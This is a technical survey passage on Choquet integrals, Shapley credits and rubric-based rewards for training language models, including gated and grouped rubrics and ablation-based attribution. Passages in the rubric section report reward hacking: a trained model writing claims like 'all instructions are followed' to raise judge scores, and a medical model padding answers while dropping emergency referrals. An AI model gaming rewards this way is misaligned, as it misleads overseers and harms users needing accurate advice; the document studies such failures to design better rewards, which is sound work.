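A preference for balanced responses doesn't by itself justify using a capacity. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also notes that plain averaging can hide a critically low reward, but it transforms the rewards so that gains below an acceptable threshold count for more than gains above it. Even averaging the square roots of the scores would put the balanced response ahead, at 0.74 to 0.70, and the average would still have a separate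 term for each criterion.

Grabisch and Labreuche give an example of preferences that no sum can represent. A university director selects students for a management course by their marks in mathematics, statistics and languages. Students who are good at mathematics are usually good at statistics too, so among them the director prefers those with better marks in languages. Among students weak in mathematics, the director prefers those with better marks in statistics.

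| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 | 12.1 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 9 | 12.7 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 | 9.1 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 9 | 8.9 |

The director prefers B to A but C to D. B and D each have two fewer points in statistics and two more in languages than A and C, respectively. The mathematics mark is the same within each pair and differs only between pairs. In any sum with one term per subject, the mathematics term therefore cancels from each comparison, even if the developer transforms the marks first. The remaining terms are the same in both comparisons, so no such sum can produce both preferences.

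The scores in the last column come from one capacity that fits. It assigns 0.5 to mathematics (M), 0.4 to statistics (S), 0.3 to languages (L), 0.6 to M and S, 0.9 to M and L, and 0.7 to S and L. In general, the first preference requires 2μ(M, S) < 1 + μ(M), and the second requires 2μ(S) > μ(S, L). (The chapter prints the first inequality the wrong way round.)

### The 2-additive form

A capacity for ArmoRM's 19 objectives would have 2^19 − 2 = 524,286 free numbers. The common remedy is a 2-additive capacity, in which Möbius coefficients are zero for groups of three or more. It has n(n + 1)/2 − 1 free numbers, or 189 for ArmoRM. The score becomes

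C(x) = Σ a_j x_j + Σ [b_jl min(x_j, x_l) + c_jl max(x_j, x_l)],

where the first sum runs over criteria and the second over pairs. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A minimum is high only if both scores are high, so it expresses synergy. A maximum needs only one high score, so it expresses redundancy.

The capacity that fits the director's preferences happens to be 2-additive, and in this form it is

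0.2M + 0.1S + 0.3L + 0.3 max(M, S) + 0.1 min(M, L).

When the mathematics mark is 16, the statistics mark doesn't affect the maximum. But the statistics mark is the maximum when the mathematics mark is 6, so losing two marks in statistics then lowers the overall score by an extra 0.6.

The Shapley values and interactions of the capacity follow directly from the weights:

φ_j = a_j + ½ Σ (b_jl + c_jl), summed over the other criteria l, and I_jl = b_jl − c_jl.

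Mathematics has a Shapley value of 0.2 + ½(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, compared with 0.25 for statistics and 0.35 for languages. Its interaction is −0.3 with statistics and +0.1 with languages. All the interaction indices give the same values for these pairs, because no interaction involves more than two criteria.

Readers still need to know which parameters a paper reports. *Multi-Dimensional Composite Endpoint Analysis via the Choquet Integral* (2026) scores patients in clinical trials with six preset weights, which sum to 1, and four preset pair interactions, which sum to −0.03. The paper calls the weights "singleton weights", but they make sense only as Shapley values. If they were the capacities of single components, the full set would have a capacity of 0.97 instead of the required 1.

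The restriction to pairs also limits how strict the formula can be. A criterion has a veto if a score of 0 on it forces the total to 0 whatever the other scores are. This requires all the weight to be on the criterion's own term and on minimums that include it, because any other weighted term could still be positive. Each minimum covers only two criteria, so at most two criteria can have a veto. If the developer spreads the weight evenly over all pairwise minimums of five criteria, a response that scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other four still gets 0.6.

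### CHOQOLATE

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) trained 2-additive Choquet integrals as layers of an image classifier. The image-text model CLIP first scores each image on a list of named concepts such as "muzzle" or "wheel". CLIP doesn't separate related concepts well, and may give "tail" a high score for a photo that shows only a cat's face. A first Choquet layer therefore merges the concept scores into eight nodes, and a second turns the nodes into class scores. Training changes only the Choquet weights. A softmax enforces the conditions on these weights, and a penalty discourages pair terms in the first layer.

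The team compared accuracy with that of four other interpretable methods, all limited to eight nodes and averaged over twenty runs:

| Dataset | Classes | CHOQOLATE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats/Dogs/Cars | 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 4 | 68.9% | 58.1% |
| COCO (types of place) | 6 | 64.2% | 56.9% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 34.2% | 35.8% |

A further experiment on CUB-200 reports 54.6% for all 200 classes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

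CHOQOLATE's nodes also depended on far fewer concepts than those of the other methods. On Cats/Dogs/Cars, one node combined ear, muzzle and torso, and another combined bodywork, license plate and engine.

The pair terms seem to contribute little to accuracy. On COCO, a version with pair terms but no softmax reached 56.9%, and adding the softmax raised this to 64.9%. When the softmax was already in place, adding the pair terms had almost no effect on accuracy or node quality, though combined with the penalty they made the nodes sparser.

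The softmax also means that a near-zero weight may partly reflect the order in which concepts gained weight during training. Kazmierczak and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer version, the gradient for each weight's underlying parameter is the product of the classification error, the current weight, and the difference between that term's value and the layer's output. A weight that is already small therefore hardly changes. On COCO, the weight of one concept per node rose quickly at first, the weights of related concepts followed, and those of unrelated concepts fell to zero.

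The team used the weights to remove unwanted concepts from trained models. In the Waterbirds training data, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The team set every first-layer weight involving a background concept to zero and rescaled the rest, which raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images from 46.5% to 68.3%. On CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, this accuracy rose from 23.9% to 37.8%, but a method that retrains with group labels reached 47.2%. The standard deviations after removal were 10 and 12 points.

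This removal rule can also delete concepts other than the intended one. Suppose half of a node's weight is on concept K alone and half is on the minimum of J and L. Removing J deletes the whole pair term, so L's Shapley value falls from 0.25 to zero and K gets all the weight.

CHOQOLATE has p² weights for p inputs, about twice as many as a 2-additive capacity needs. The extra weights are unnecessary because min(x_j, x_l) + max(x_j, x_l) = x_j + x_l, so adding 0.1 to both b_jl and c_jl and subtracting 0.1 from both a_j and a_l doesn't change any output. A positive c_jl alone is therefore not evidence that inputs j and l are redundant. The Shapley values and the difference b_jl − c_jl don't have this problem because such changes leave them the same.

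### No reward model yet

No published reward model or panel of language-model judges appears to combine its scores with a Choquet integral. The closest use is probably in *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They ask a language model whether one event in a text precedes another, is necessary for it and is sufficient for it, then combine the answers with a Choquet integral to decide whether the first event caused the second. Their system beat the second-best unsupervised method by 6.2% in F1 score, but it judges causal claims, not response quality.

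Recent work on combining judges and rewards uses other methods. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge a weight that depends on the example, and combines the judges' whole score distributions. The "fuzzy" method for evaluating language models in He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) uses fuzzy numbers, which express uncertainty about a score, rather than fuzzy measures.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) combines several objectives with a weighted p-norm. A single exponent p sets the direction of every interaction. The formula therefore can't treat accuracy and safety as complementary while treating two near-duplicate helpfulness scores as redundant, but a 2-additive capacity can.

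### Scores need a common scale

Sorting the scores requires assuming that an accuracy of 0.9 really is higher than a safety of 0.2. Grabisch and Labreuche call this assumption "very strong". They note that a car buyer usually can't say whether fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km is better than a top speed of 200 km/h.

The assumption generally fails for experts trained on preference pairs, because their training doesn't fix the zero point of each expert's scale. Suppose a developer adds 1 to every safety score, which leaves each expert's own preferences unchanged. Under an equal-weight mean, two responses that scored (0.9, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.55), with safety second, remain tied. Under the Choquet integral, the combined preference reverses. The balanced response led by 0.55 to 0.41 before the change, but with the new scores of (0.9, 1.2) and (0.55, 1.55), it loses by 0.85 to 0.99.

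CHOQOLATE rescales every concept score so that the lowest in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A safety score of 0.5 still isn't necessarily as satisfactory as an accuracy score of 0.5. Grabisch and Labreuche instead ask the decision maker to identify two levels on each criterion, such as unacceptable and fully satisfactory, that mean the same across criteria. Annotators could do this for named criteria, but could hardly do it for MiCRo's unnamed experts.

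### Higher scores can never hurt

Because a capacity is monotone, raising a score never lowers the total. *RIGA* uses this property to guarantee that an option at least as good as another on every criterion never ranks below it. In a reward model, the same property would prevent training from rewarding a response for getting worse on some criterion.

The guarantee also rules out interactions that reward models may need. Confident wording makes an accurate answer better but an inaccurate one worse, so a higher confidence score should lower the reward when accuracy is low. A capacity can stop confidence from raising the reward in that case, but it can't make confidence lower it. Criteria that are always harmful are less of a problem, since a developer can reverse them, for example by scoring brevity instead of verbosity. CHOQOLATE has a similar limit, because its nodes can't count the absence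 of ears as evidence for a car.

The Choquet integral is also well defined for non-monotone set functions. A developer could use one to penalise confident errors, but would lose the guarantee that monotonicity provides.

### Recovering a capacity from preferences

*Non-linear traces of Choquet type on AF algebras* (2026) recalls that each Choquet integral comes from exactly one capacity μ. Anyone who can evaluate the integral on chosen scores can find μ(S) by entering 1 for the criteria in S and 0 for the rest. Preference data contain much less information about μ, because each response involves only the nested groups of criteria given by sorting its own scores. For ArmoRM, these groups would account for 18 of the 524,286 free values.

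Even the sign of an interaction may remain open. The director's two preferences also fit

0.3S + 0.2L + 0.1 min(M, S) + 0.4 min(M, L),

which gives students A to D scores of 9.4, 9.8, 8.3 and 8.1. Under this formula, mathematics and statistics have an interaction of +0.1 instead of −0.3, although the director's reason for the preferences was that the two subjects overlap.

*On the interpretation of the interaction index between criteria* (Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou, 2022) proves that when options either pass or fail each criterion, any strict preferences that a capacity can fit can also be fitted by a capacity that makes every interaction positive. This capacity gives the full set of criteria a value of 1 and all other groups tiny values, ordered to match the preferences, so an option gets nearly all the value only by passing every criterion. Strict preferences among pass-or-fail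 options therefore can't establish that two criteria are redundant, but ties can, for example when an annotator is indifferent between passing one criterion and passing both.

For graded scores, Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues use linear programming to test whether the sign of an interaction is reliable. The test searches for a capacity that fits all the preferences but gives the interaction the opposite sign. The sign is reliable only if no such capacity exists. In their hiring example, three judgments about candidates didn't determine whether degree, experience and age had a negative joint interaction. They consider the test practical for up to about 12 criteria.

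Reward-model training may do better than these results suggest, since it uses how often annotators choose each response as well as which one they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those frequencies give the size of the margin, which constrains the capacity more than the sign alone does. But this requires many comparisons with varied combinations of scores, and the Bradley-Terry model has to be right.

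### One capacity, many games

Knowing the capacity isn't enough to determine how much each criterion contributed to a particular response's score. If removing a criterion means setting its score to 0, each response has its own game, in which the Möbius coefficient of a group T is m(T) times the lowest score in T. The capacity is the game for a response that scores 1 on every criterion. For the response with an accuracy of 0.9 and a safety of 0.2, the coefficients are 0.27 for accuracy, 0.06 for safety and 0.08 for the pair.

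| Quantity | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the capacity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value for this response | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Effect of a small increase, per unit of score | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The first row describes the formula in general, as CHOQOLATE's explanations do. The second divides this response's 0.41 and gives three quarters of it to accuracy. A developer who wants to improve the response needs the third row, which favours safety because the lower score limits the pair's term.

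The score also depends on the removal rule. Setting safety to 0 treats the response as completely unsafe and lowers its score from 0.41 to 0.27. Dropping safety from the criteria and rescaling the capacity leaves only accuracy and raises the score to 0.9.

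## Rewards with hard gates and criteria that must hold together

In 2026 several teams built interactions into rewards without using a Choquet integral. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A language model judges a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. The criteria have readable descriptions, and their weights are usually fixed numbers rather than the output of a router.

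The usual formula is a weighted sum,

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the weight of criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the teams train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above their group's average more likely.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

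Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is an urgent referral to hospital. A response that meets every criterion except the referral scores 0.97, while a short response that makes the referral and meets nine others scores 0.33. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training on such a reward favours the easy points, because a reminder to drink water earns as much as a correct decision about an emergency.

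The paper tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics. Coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria include whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

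Before training the model, the team could see the problem in the reward by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Even a paraphrase changed it by about one point.

How much appropriateness fell depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was only 8.2 points. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

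Giving important criteria more weight may not solve the problem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the labels "hard" and "soft" into fixed weights in a normalised sum, so missing a hard criterion lowers the score more, but meeting enough soft criteria can still make up for it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weights of critical criteria and setting those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero left appropriateness at 25.3.

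### Masks for essential criteria

A mask is a factor of 0 or 1 that multiplies the whole score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional and compute

R = m_content × m_format × Σ w_k s_k.

The scores s_k can be fractions here. The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Additional criteria therefore can't make up for a failed essential one. The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages.

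Yu and colleagues trained a model that answers questions about images, and compared their reward with one that checks only the final answer. With their reward, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 on three training datasets. These gains don't show that the mask helps, because the method also changed how the judge checks criteria and how scores are scaled, and the team reports no run without the mask. They also didn't compare the reward with a weighted sum of the same criteria.

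A response's reward depends on the other responses to the same prompt, because the method rescales each criterion's scores within that group before applying the mask. If all the scores are above a threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. A response that scores 0.91 on two essential criteria can therefore drop to 0.5 on both and get a reward of zero, only because the other responses did slightly better. Dividing the credit for such a reward requires holding the other responses fixed.

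In two related designs, a failure lowers only part of the score. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents to act safely. Violating one strict criterion gives a whole dimension of the rubric a penalty score, and the reward then averages the dimensions. *MetaRubric* (2026) takes the minimum of several assessments of each criterion, then applies a cap and a quality multiplier to the whole response.

### Credit in a gated rubric

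To see how a gate changes the credits, suppose a rubric has an essential criterion E with weight 0.4 and two additional criteria, A and B, with weight 0.3 each. The reward is zero unless the response meets E. The criteria are the players, and v(S) is the reward for a response that meets exactly the criteria in S.

The Möbius coefficients are 0.4 for E, 0.3 for E with A, and 0.3 for E with B. The rest are zero, because A and B earn nothing without E and don't affect each other. The Shapley value splits each pair's coefficient equally between its members, so E gets 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7, and A and B get 0.15 each.

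| | E | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The stated weights are therefore not the credits. The Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values here because no interaction involves more than two criteria. For the same reason, an order-two explanation predicts every reward exactly, but no set of single credits can:

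| Criteria met | Actual reward | Sum of stated weights | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| E and either A or B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between a criterion's weight and its credit grows with the number of gates. If g essential criteria must all hold, the Shapley value of an additional criterion is its weight divided by g + 1. Shifting weight between essential criteria changes nothing, because the reward depends only on their total weight.

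With pass-or-fail verdicts, any rule that combines them into a reward is a capacity if the reward is 0 when no criteria are met, 1 when all are met, and never falls when another criterion is met. Masks, all-must-pass rules and weighted sums with non-negative weights all qualify. A developer who writes such a rule has chosen a weight for every group of criteria, perhaps without realising it. The Choquet integral would add something only if the criteria had graded scores.

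A response that meets A and B but not E gets a reward of zero, and so does every coalition of the criteria it meets. All its credits are therefore zero, which is a correct division, but a developer can't use it to see what went wrong. Dividing the lost reward among the failed criteria is more useful. The loss is 1 if E and A both fail, 1 if only E fails, and 0.3 if only A fails, so when both fail, the Shapley values of the loss are 0.85 for E and 0.15 for A. These shares still don't predict the effect of a repair, since repairing only E recovers 0.7 and repairing only A recovers nothing.

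In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) divide blame this way for rubrics in which every check must pass. A single failed check is enough to reject an output, so the failed checks form an OR game. If F is the set of failed checks, each has a Shapley value of 1/|F|, which can be computed without sampling.

These shares, summed over labelled outputs, show how much each check contributes to catching flawed outputs and to wrongly rejecting correct ones. Asgari and colleagues also use a leave-one-out measure, which counts the flawed outputs that only one check rejected and that would pass if a developer deleted that check. When language models revised rubrics without seeing human labels, this measure showed the risk of deleting checks more clearly than the shares did. The models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught and only 2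 had wrongly rejected anything.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a design called ProRubric, which has several gates instead of one. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. In emergency medicine, these might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. If group k has a total weight of W_k, the reward is

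R = Σ W_k × (product of s_i over the criteria in group k) / Σ W_k.

The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. Penalty criteria enter as things the response must avoid.

Multiplying the criteria instead of summing them gives less reward for isolated fragments and more for the last missing piece of a nearly complete group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria and total weight W. In a weighted sum, raising the probability that one criterion holds increases the expected reward at a rate of W/3. In the product, the rate is W times the probability that the other two hold. If each of those holds independently half the time, the rate is W/4, and if each holds 90% of the time, it is 0.81W.

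Within a group, the criteria form an AND game, in which the group earns W_k only if every criterion is met. Each criterion's Shapley value is therefore an equal share of W_k, so two criteria with weights of 5 and 1 would get 3 each. This division describes the intended rule better than it describes the actual judgment. The language model rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that voids the whole group. The judge then returns one verdict on the paragraph, not one per criterion, so the natural player is the group.

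The team compared several rewards in medical training, with three runs of each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
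| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Halving the response limit, which made answers 42% shorter, recovered only 1.1 points. This is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused part of the loss, but weaker evidence for hard conjunctions, because partial credit and a single overall score from 1 to 10 worked about as well. The paper doesn't claim that a hard AND is better.

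ProRubric also left appropriateness well below the untrained model's level. The reward still adds up across groups, so longer answers can still score higher. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In science, where criteria require derivations and not just mentions, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

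### Dependencies between criteria

A group treats its criteria symmetrically, but some dependencies run in one direction. Credit for using evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, while correct facts are valuable without cited evidence. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such dependencies as a graph with arrows from each parent criterion to the criteria that depend on it. Their method, GEAR, starts from the judge's score p_i for each criterion, a number between 0 and 1, and computes an adjusted score

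q_i = p_i × Π [q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji], with the product running over the parents j of criterion i.

The reward is the weighted sum of the q_i, divided by the total positive weight. Criterion i keeps a fraction λ_ji of its score when its parent j fails. This fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. Setting every λ to 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, while setting every λ to 0 and using pass-or-fail verdicts gives hard gates.

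If E is a strong prerequisite of A and B in the three-criterion rubric, GEAR gives a response that meets only A and B a reward of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, compared with 0.6 from the weighted sum and 0 from the hard gate. The Shapley values become 0.64 for E and 0.18 each for A and B. GEAR also reduces the reward more gradually than a hard gate when the judge is unsure. If E scores 0.5 while A and B score 1, A and B each keep 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of their weight, and the reward is 0.56.

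GEAR's rule isn't always a capacity, because meeting a criterion can lower the reward. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer may apply only if the response meets the parent criterion, "gives clinical advice", so meeting that criterion activates the penalty.

Lv and colleagues trained two language models with the three rules and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

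| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates, although they used the same graph as GEAR. GEAR's benefit also depends on the graph, since randomly rewiring the arrows lowered its score on the medical benchmark from 62.9 to 55.8, below the weighted sum's 56.7. A developer can get about half of GEAR's benefit without a new formula by writing each dependency into the text of the criterion and then using a weighted sum. This raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

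The team also tested the rules on 300 cases that people had labelled. GEAR cut the credit given despite a failed parent from 0.082 to 0.010. When the dependency was satisfied, it kept 65% of the credit that the dependent criterion had earned, compared with 23% under hard gates. GEAR still withholds about a third of the credit that should count, and it can't represent cases where either of two criteria would be enough.

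### Equal weights with unequal gains

Stated weights can mislead even when a rubric has no gates. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues studied judges whose score for a criterion is the log-probability of answering "Yes" minus that of answering "No". They define a criterion's gain Δ_k as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. If the reward is the plain average over K criteria, meeting criterion k raises it by Δ_k / K on average, not by 1/K. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3.

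Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 14, 3 and 3. A response that meets only the first earns 14/3 above the baseline, and a response that meets only the other two earns 6/3, so the response that meets fewer criteria scores higher. The expected credits for a response that meets all three are 70%, 15% and 15% of the total. These match the Shapley values in the gated rubric, but failing the first criterion removes 70% of the reward here and all of it in the gated rubric.

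Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

R_i − R_j = B + G + E.

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, G is the part that comes from unequal gains, and E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. In the example, B is 2.22 in favour of the response that meets two criteria, G is −4.89, and E is zero. On real data, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response, but 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

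Weights that give every criterion an equal effect do not necessarily rank responses best. When Fan and colleagues divided each criterion's scores by its gain, using the true labels, the share of prompts whose responses the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's noise.

Their alternative is to clip extreme scores. For each prompt, they pool the scores of all responses on all criteria, split them into a low and a high cluster, and limit every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised the share to 77.2%. A model trained on the clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 when trained on raw scores and 43.3 before training. Clipping doesn't always improve ranking, though. With a stronger judge and equal weights, it lowered the share from 81.6% to 81.0% on the dataset's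 test split.

Clipping also affects attribution because the clipping limits depend on every criterion's scores. Deleting one criterion and recomputing the limits changes the contributions of the others, so the game is additive only if the analyst keeps the original limits.

### Sparse rewards and wrong verdicts

A strict gate can leave GRPO with almost no training signal, because a group whose responses all have the same reward provides none. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward was above zero for only 21 of 6,000 responses, and a response that earned 92% of the rubric's points got zero. A hybrid reward was above zero for 62.2% of responses. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that with a binary search reward, rewards differed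 within only 6.5% of groups.

The version of ProRubric with a single group of criteria had a milder form of this problem. About two thirds of its GRPO groups had identical rewards. Possibly because of this, its coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria, but its appropriateness was no lower.

Strict rewards can still work when models often pass. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow lists of explicit instructions and reports that it scored 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with a reward for the fraction of criteria met. It reports 55.7 for an equal mix of the two, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8. Before this training, the model already met every criterion on 51.4% of the benchmark's prompts, so it probably earned full marks often enough to learn from them. The benchmark also counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours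 the all-or-nothing reward.

The other drawback of a gate is that it relies on single verdicts. In the three-criterion rubric, an otherwise perfect response that is wrongly failed on E loses its whole reward, whereas under a weighted sum it would lose 0.4. The risk grows with the number of gates. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if ten checks each independently fail 5% of correct outputs, only 0.95^10 ≈ 60% of correct outputs pass all ten, even though no single check looks bad.

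One of their machine-written rubrics passed 5.6% of correct security reports. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording by a language model left it at 5.6%. But allowing one failed check also lets through every flawed report that only one check would have caught.

Other teams try to make the verdicts more reliable. When a criterion has a definite answer, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the response's answer without seeing the correct one, then a program compares the two. On responses designed to fool the judge, their system gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program. *AdvancedIF* trained its judge on human verdicts, which raised the judge's agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728.

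Early in that project, the model learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed" into its responses to get higher scores from the judge. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against cut-off answers. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward.

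## Estimating contributions from a limited number of ablations

An analyst can compute a rubric's reward for every coalition of criteria because evaluating the formula takes almost no time. Some gated reward models are nearly as fast to evaluate. For components inside a neural network, each coalition requires running the network again, so the analyst has to estimate credits from a sample of ablations, which are runs with some components removed.

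### Exact credits from stored scores

Suppose a gated reward model has 20 experts, each a linear head on a frozen language model. The language model does nearly all the computation, and removing a head doesn't affect it, so the analyst needs to run it only once on each response in a preference pair. The analyst stores the 20 router weights and the 20 experts' margins. From these 40 numbers, a program can calculate the margins of all 2^20 = 1,048,576 coalitions, under either zeroing or rescaling.

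If each coalition in the list differs from the one before by a single expert, every new margin takes two additions or subtractions and one division. An ordinary computer can fill the whole table for one pair in well under a second. The analyst can use the same stored numbers to compute the winner, the preference probability, the accuracy over a dataset, and the training loss that *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang et al.) uses, which is based on the average of the experts' probabilities. The analyst can then compute any value or interaction index without sampling error.

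Stored outputs can also be reused when the experts are separate networks, as long as the model combines their scores only at the end. For DMoERM, an analyst could store the experts' embeddings and rerun only the small merging network. But each extra expert doubles the number of coalitions, so 40 experts would have about a trillion. Stored outputs also show only how the trained model behaves with experts removed, not how a model trained without them would behave.

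Storing scores doesn't help with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, because removing a head changes the input to every later layer. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), measuring one coalition's accuracy on 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, measuring every coalition that can be formed from just 20 heads would take three weeks, and the model has 1,024 heads.

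### Testing predictions on new coalitions

An estimate needs a test of faithfulness, and the usual one is R² on held-out coalitions, meaning coalitions that the analyst did not use to fit the credits:

R² = 1 − Σ [predicted v(S) − v(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − mean v]².

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1. Predicting the average output for every coalition gives an R² of 0, and a worse prediction gives a negative R². Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can be 1 even when R² is 0.

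In the rescaled three-expert game, the Shapley values have an R² of 0.78 over all eight coalitions, and the Banzhaf values have an R² of 0.86. Adding pair credits with Faith-Banzhaf raises R² to 0.98, but the resulting explanation still predicts the wrong winner for the full model. R² measures average accuracy over the coalitions tested, so analysts should state how many components were missing from those coalitions when they report it.

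### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimator of the Shapley value follows its definition. The analyst adds the components one at a time in a random order, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each component's changes over many orders. Each order takes n evaluations and gives one marginal effect per component. The changes in an order always add up to v(N) − v(empty), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after a single order.

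The individual credits can be noisy, however. In the rescaled game, expert C's marginal effect is −4 if it joins first and about −1 if it joins last. The effect has a standard deviation of 1.34 over random orders, so its average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.13. Reducing that to 0.013 takes 10,000 orders.

Estimating interactions between pairs takes more evaluations than estimating individual contributions. For the Shapley interaction index, the analyst can use a pair's discrete derivative only from orders in which its two members are adjacent. With 96 heads, that is one order in 48. The Shapley-Taylor index can use every order for every pair, but it requires evaluating many coalitions that don't occur in the order. With 20 components, updating all 190 pairs from one order takes 210 evaluations, compared with 20 for individual contributions.

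### Using each measurement for every credit

The SHAP-IQ estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues avoids this waste. Every discrete derivative is a sum of coalition values with plus and minus signs, so the terms of an index can be regrouped by coalition. If the empty coalition is worth 0, the index for a group S becomes

I(S) = Σ v(T) × (−1)^(|S| − k) × m(|T| − k), summed over all coalitions T.

Here k is the number of members of S that are in T, and m(t) is the weight that the index gives to a discrete derivative with t other components in place. The coalition values no longer depend on S, so one measurement updates the estimate for every group.

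In the rescaled game, C alone has a margin of −4. This measurement adds 0.67 to each of the Shapley values of A and B and subtracts 1.33 from C's. The three changes cancel, so the values still sum to the correct total however few coalitions the analyst samples. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ also preserves this property, called efficiency, for n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index, though not for Faith-Shap.

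The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure all the smallest and largest coalitions, as far as the budget allows.
2. Draw coalitions of the remaining sizes at random, with known probabilities.
3. Multiply each sampled output by its weight in the formula, divide by the probability of drawing that coalition, average the results and add the exact part from step 1.

The estimates are unbiased. After K random draws, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ² / (Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single draw's contribution.

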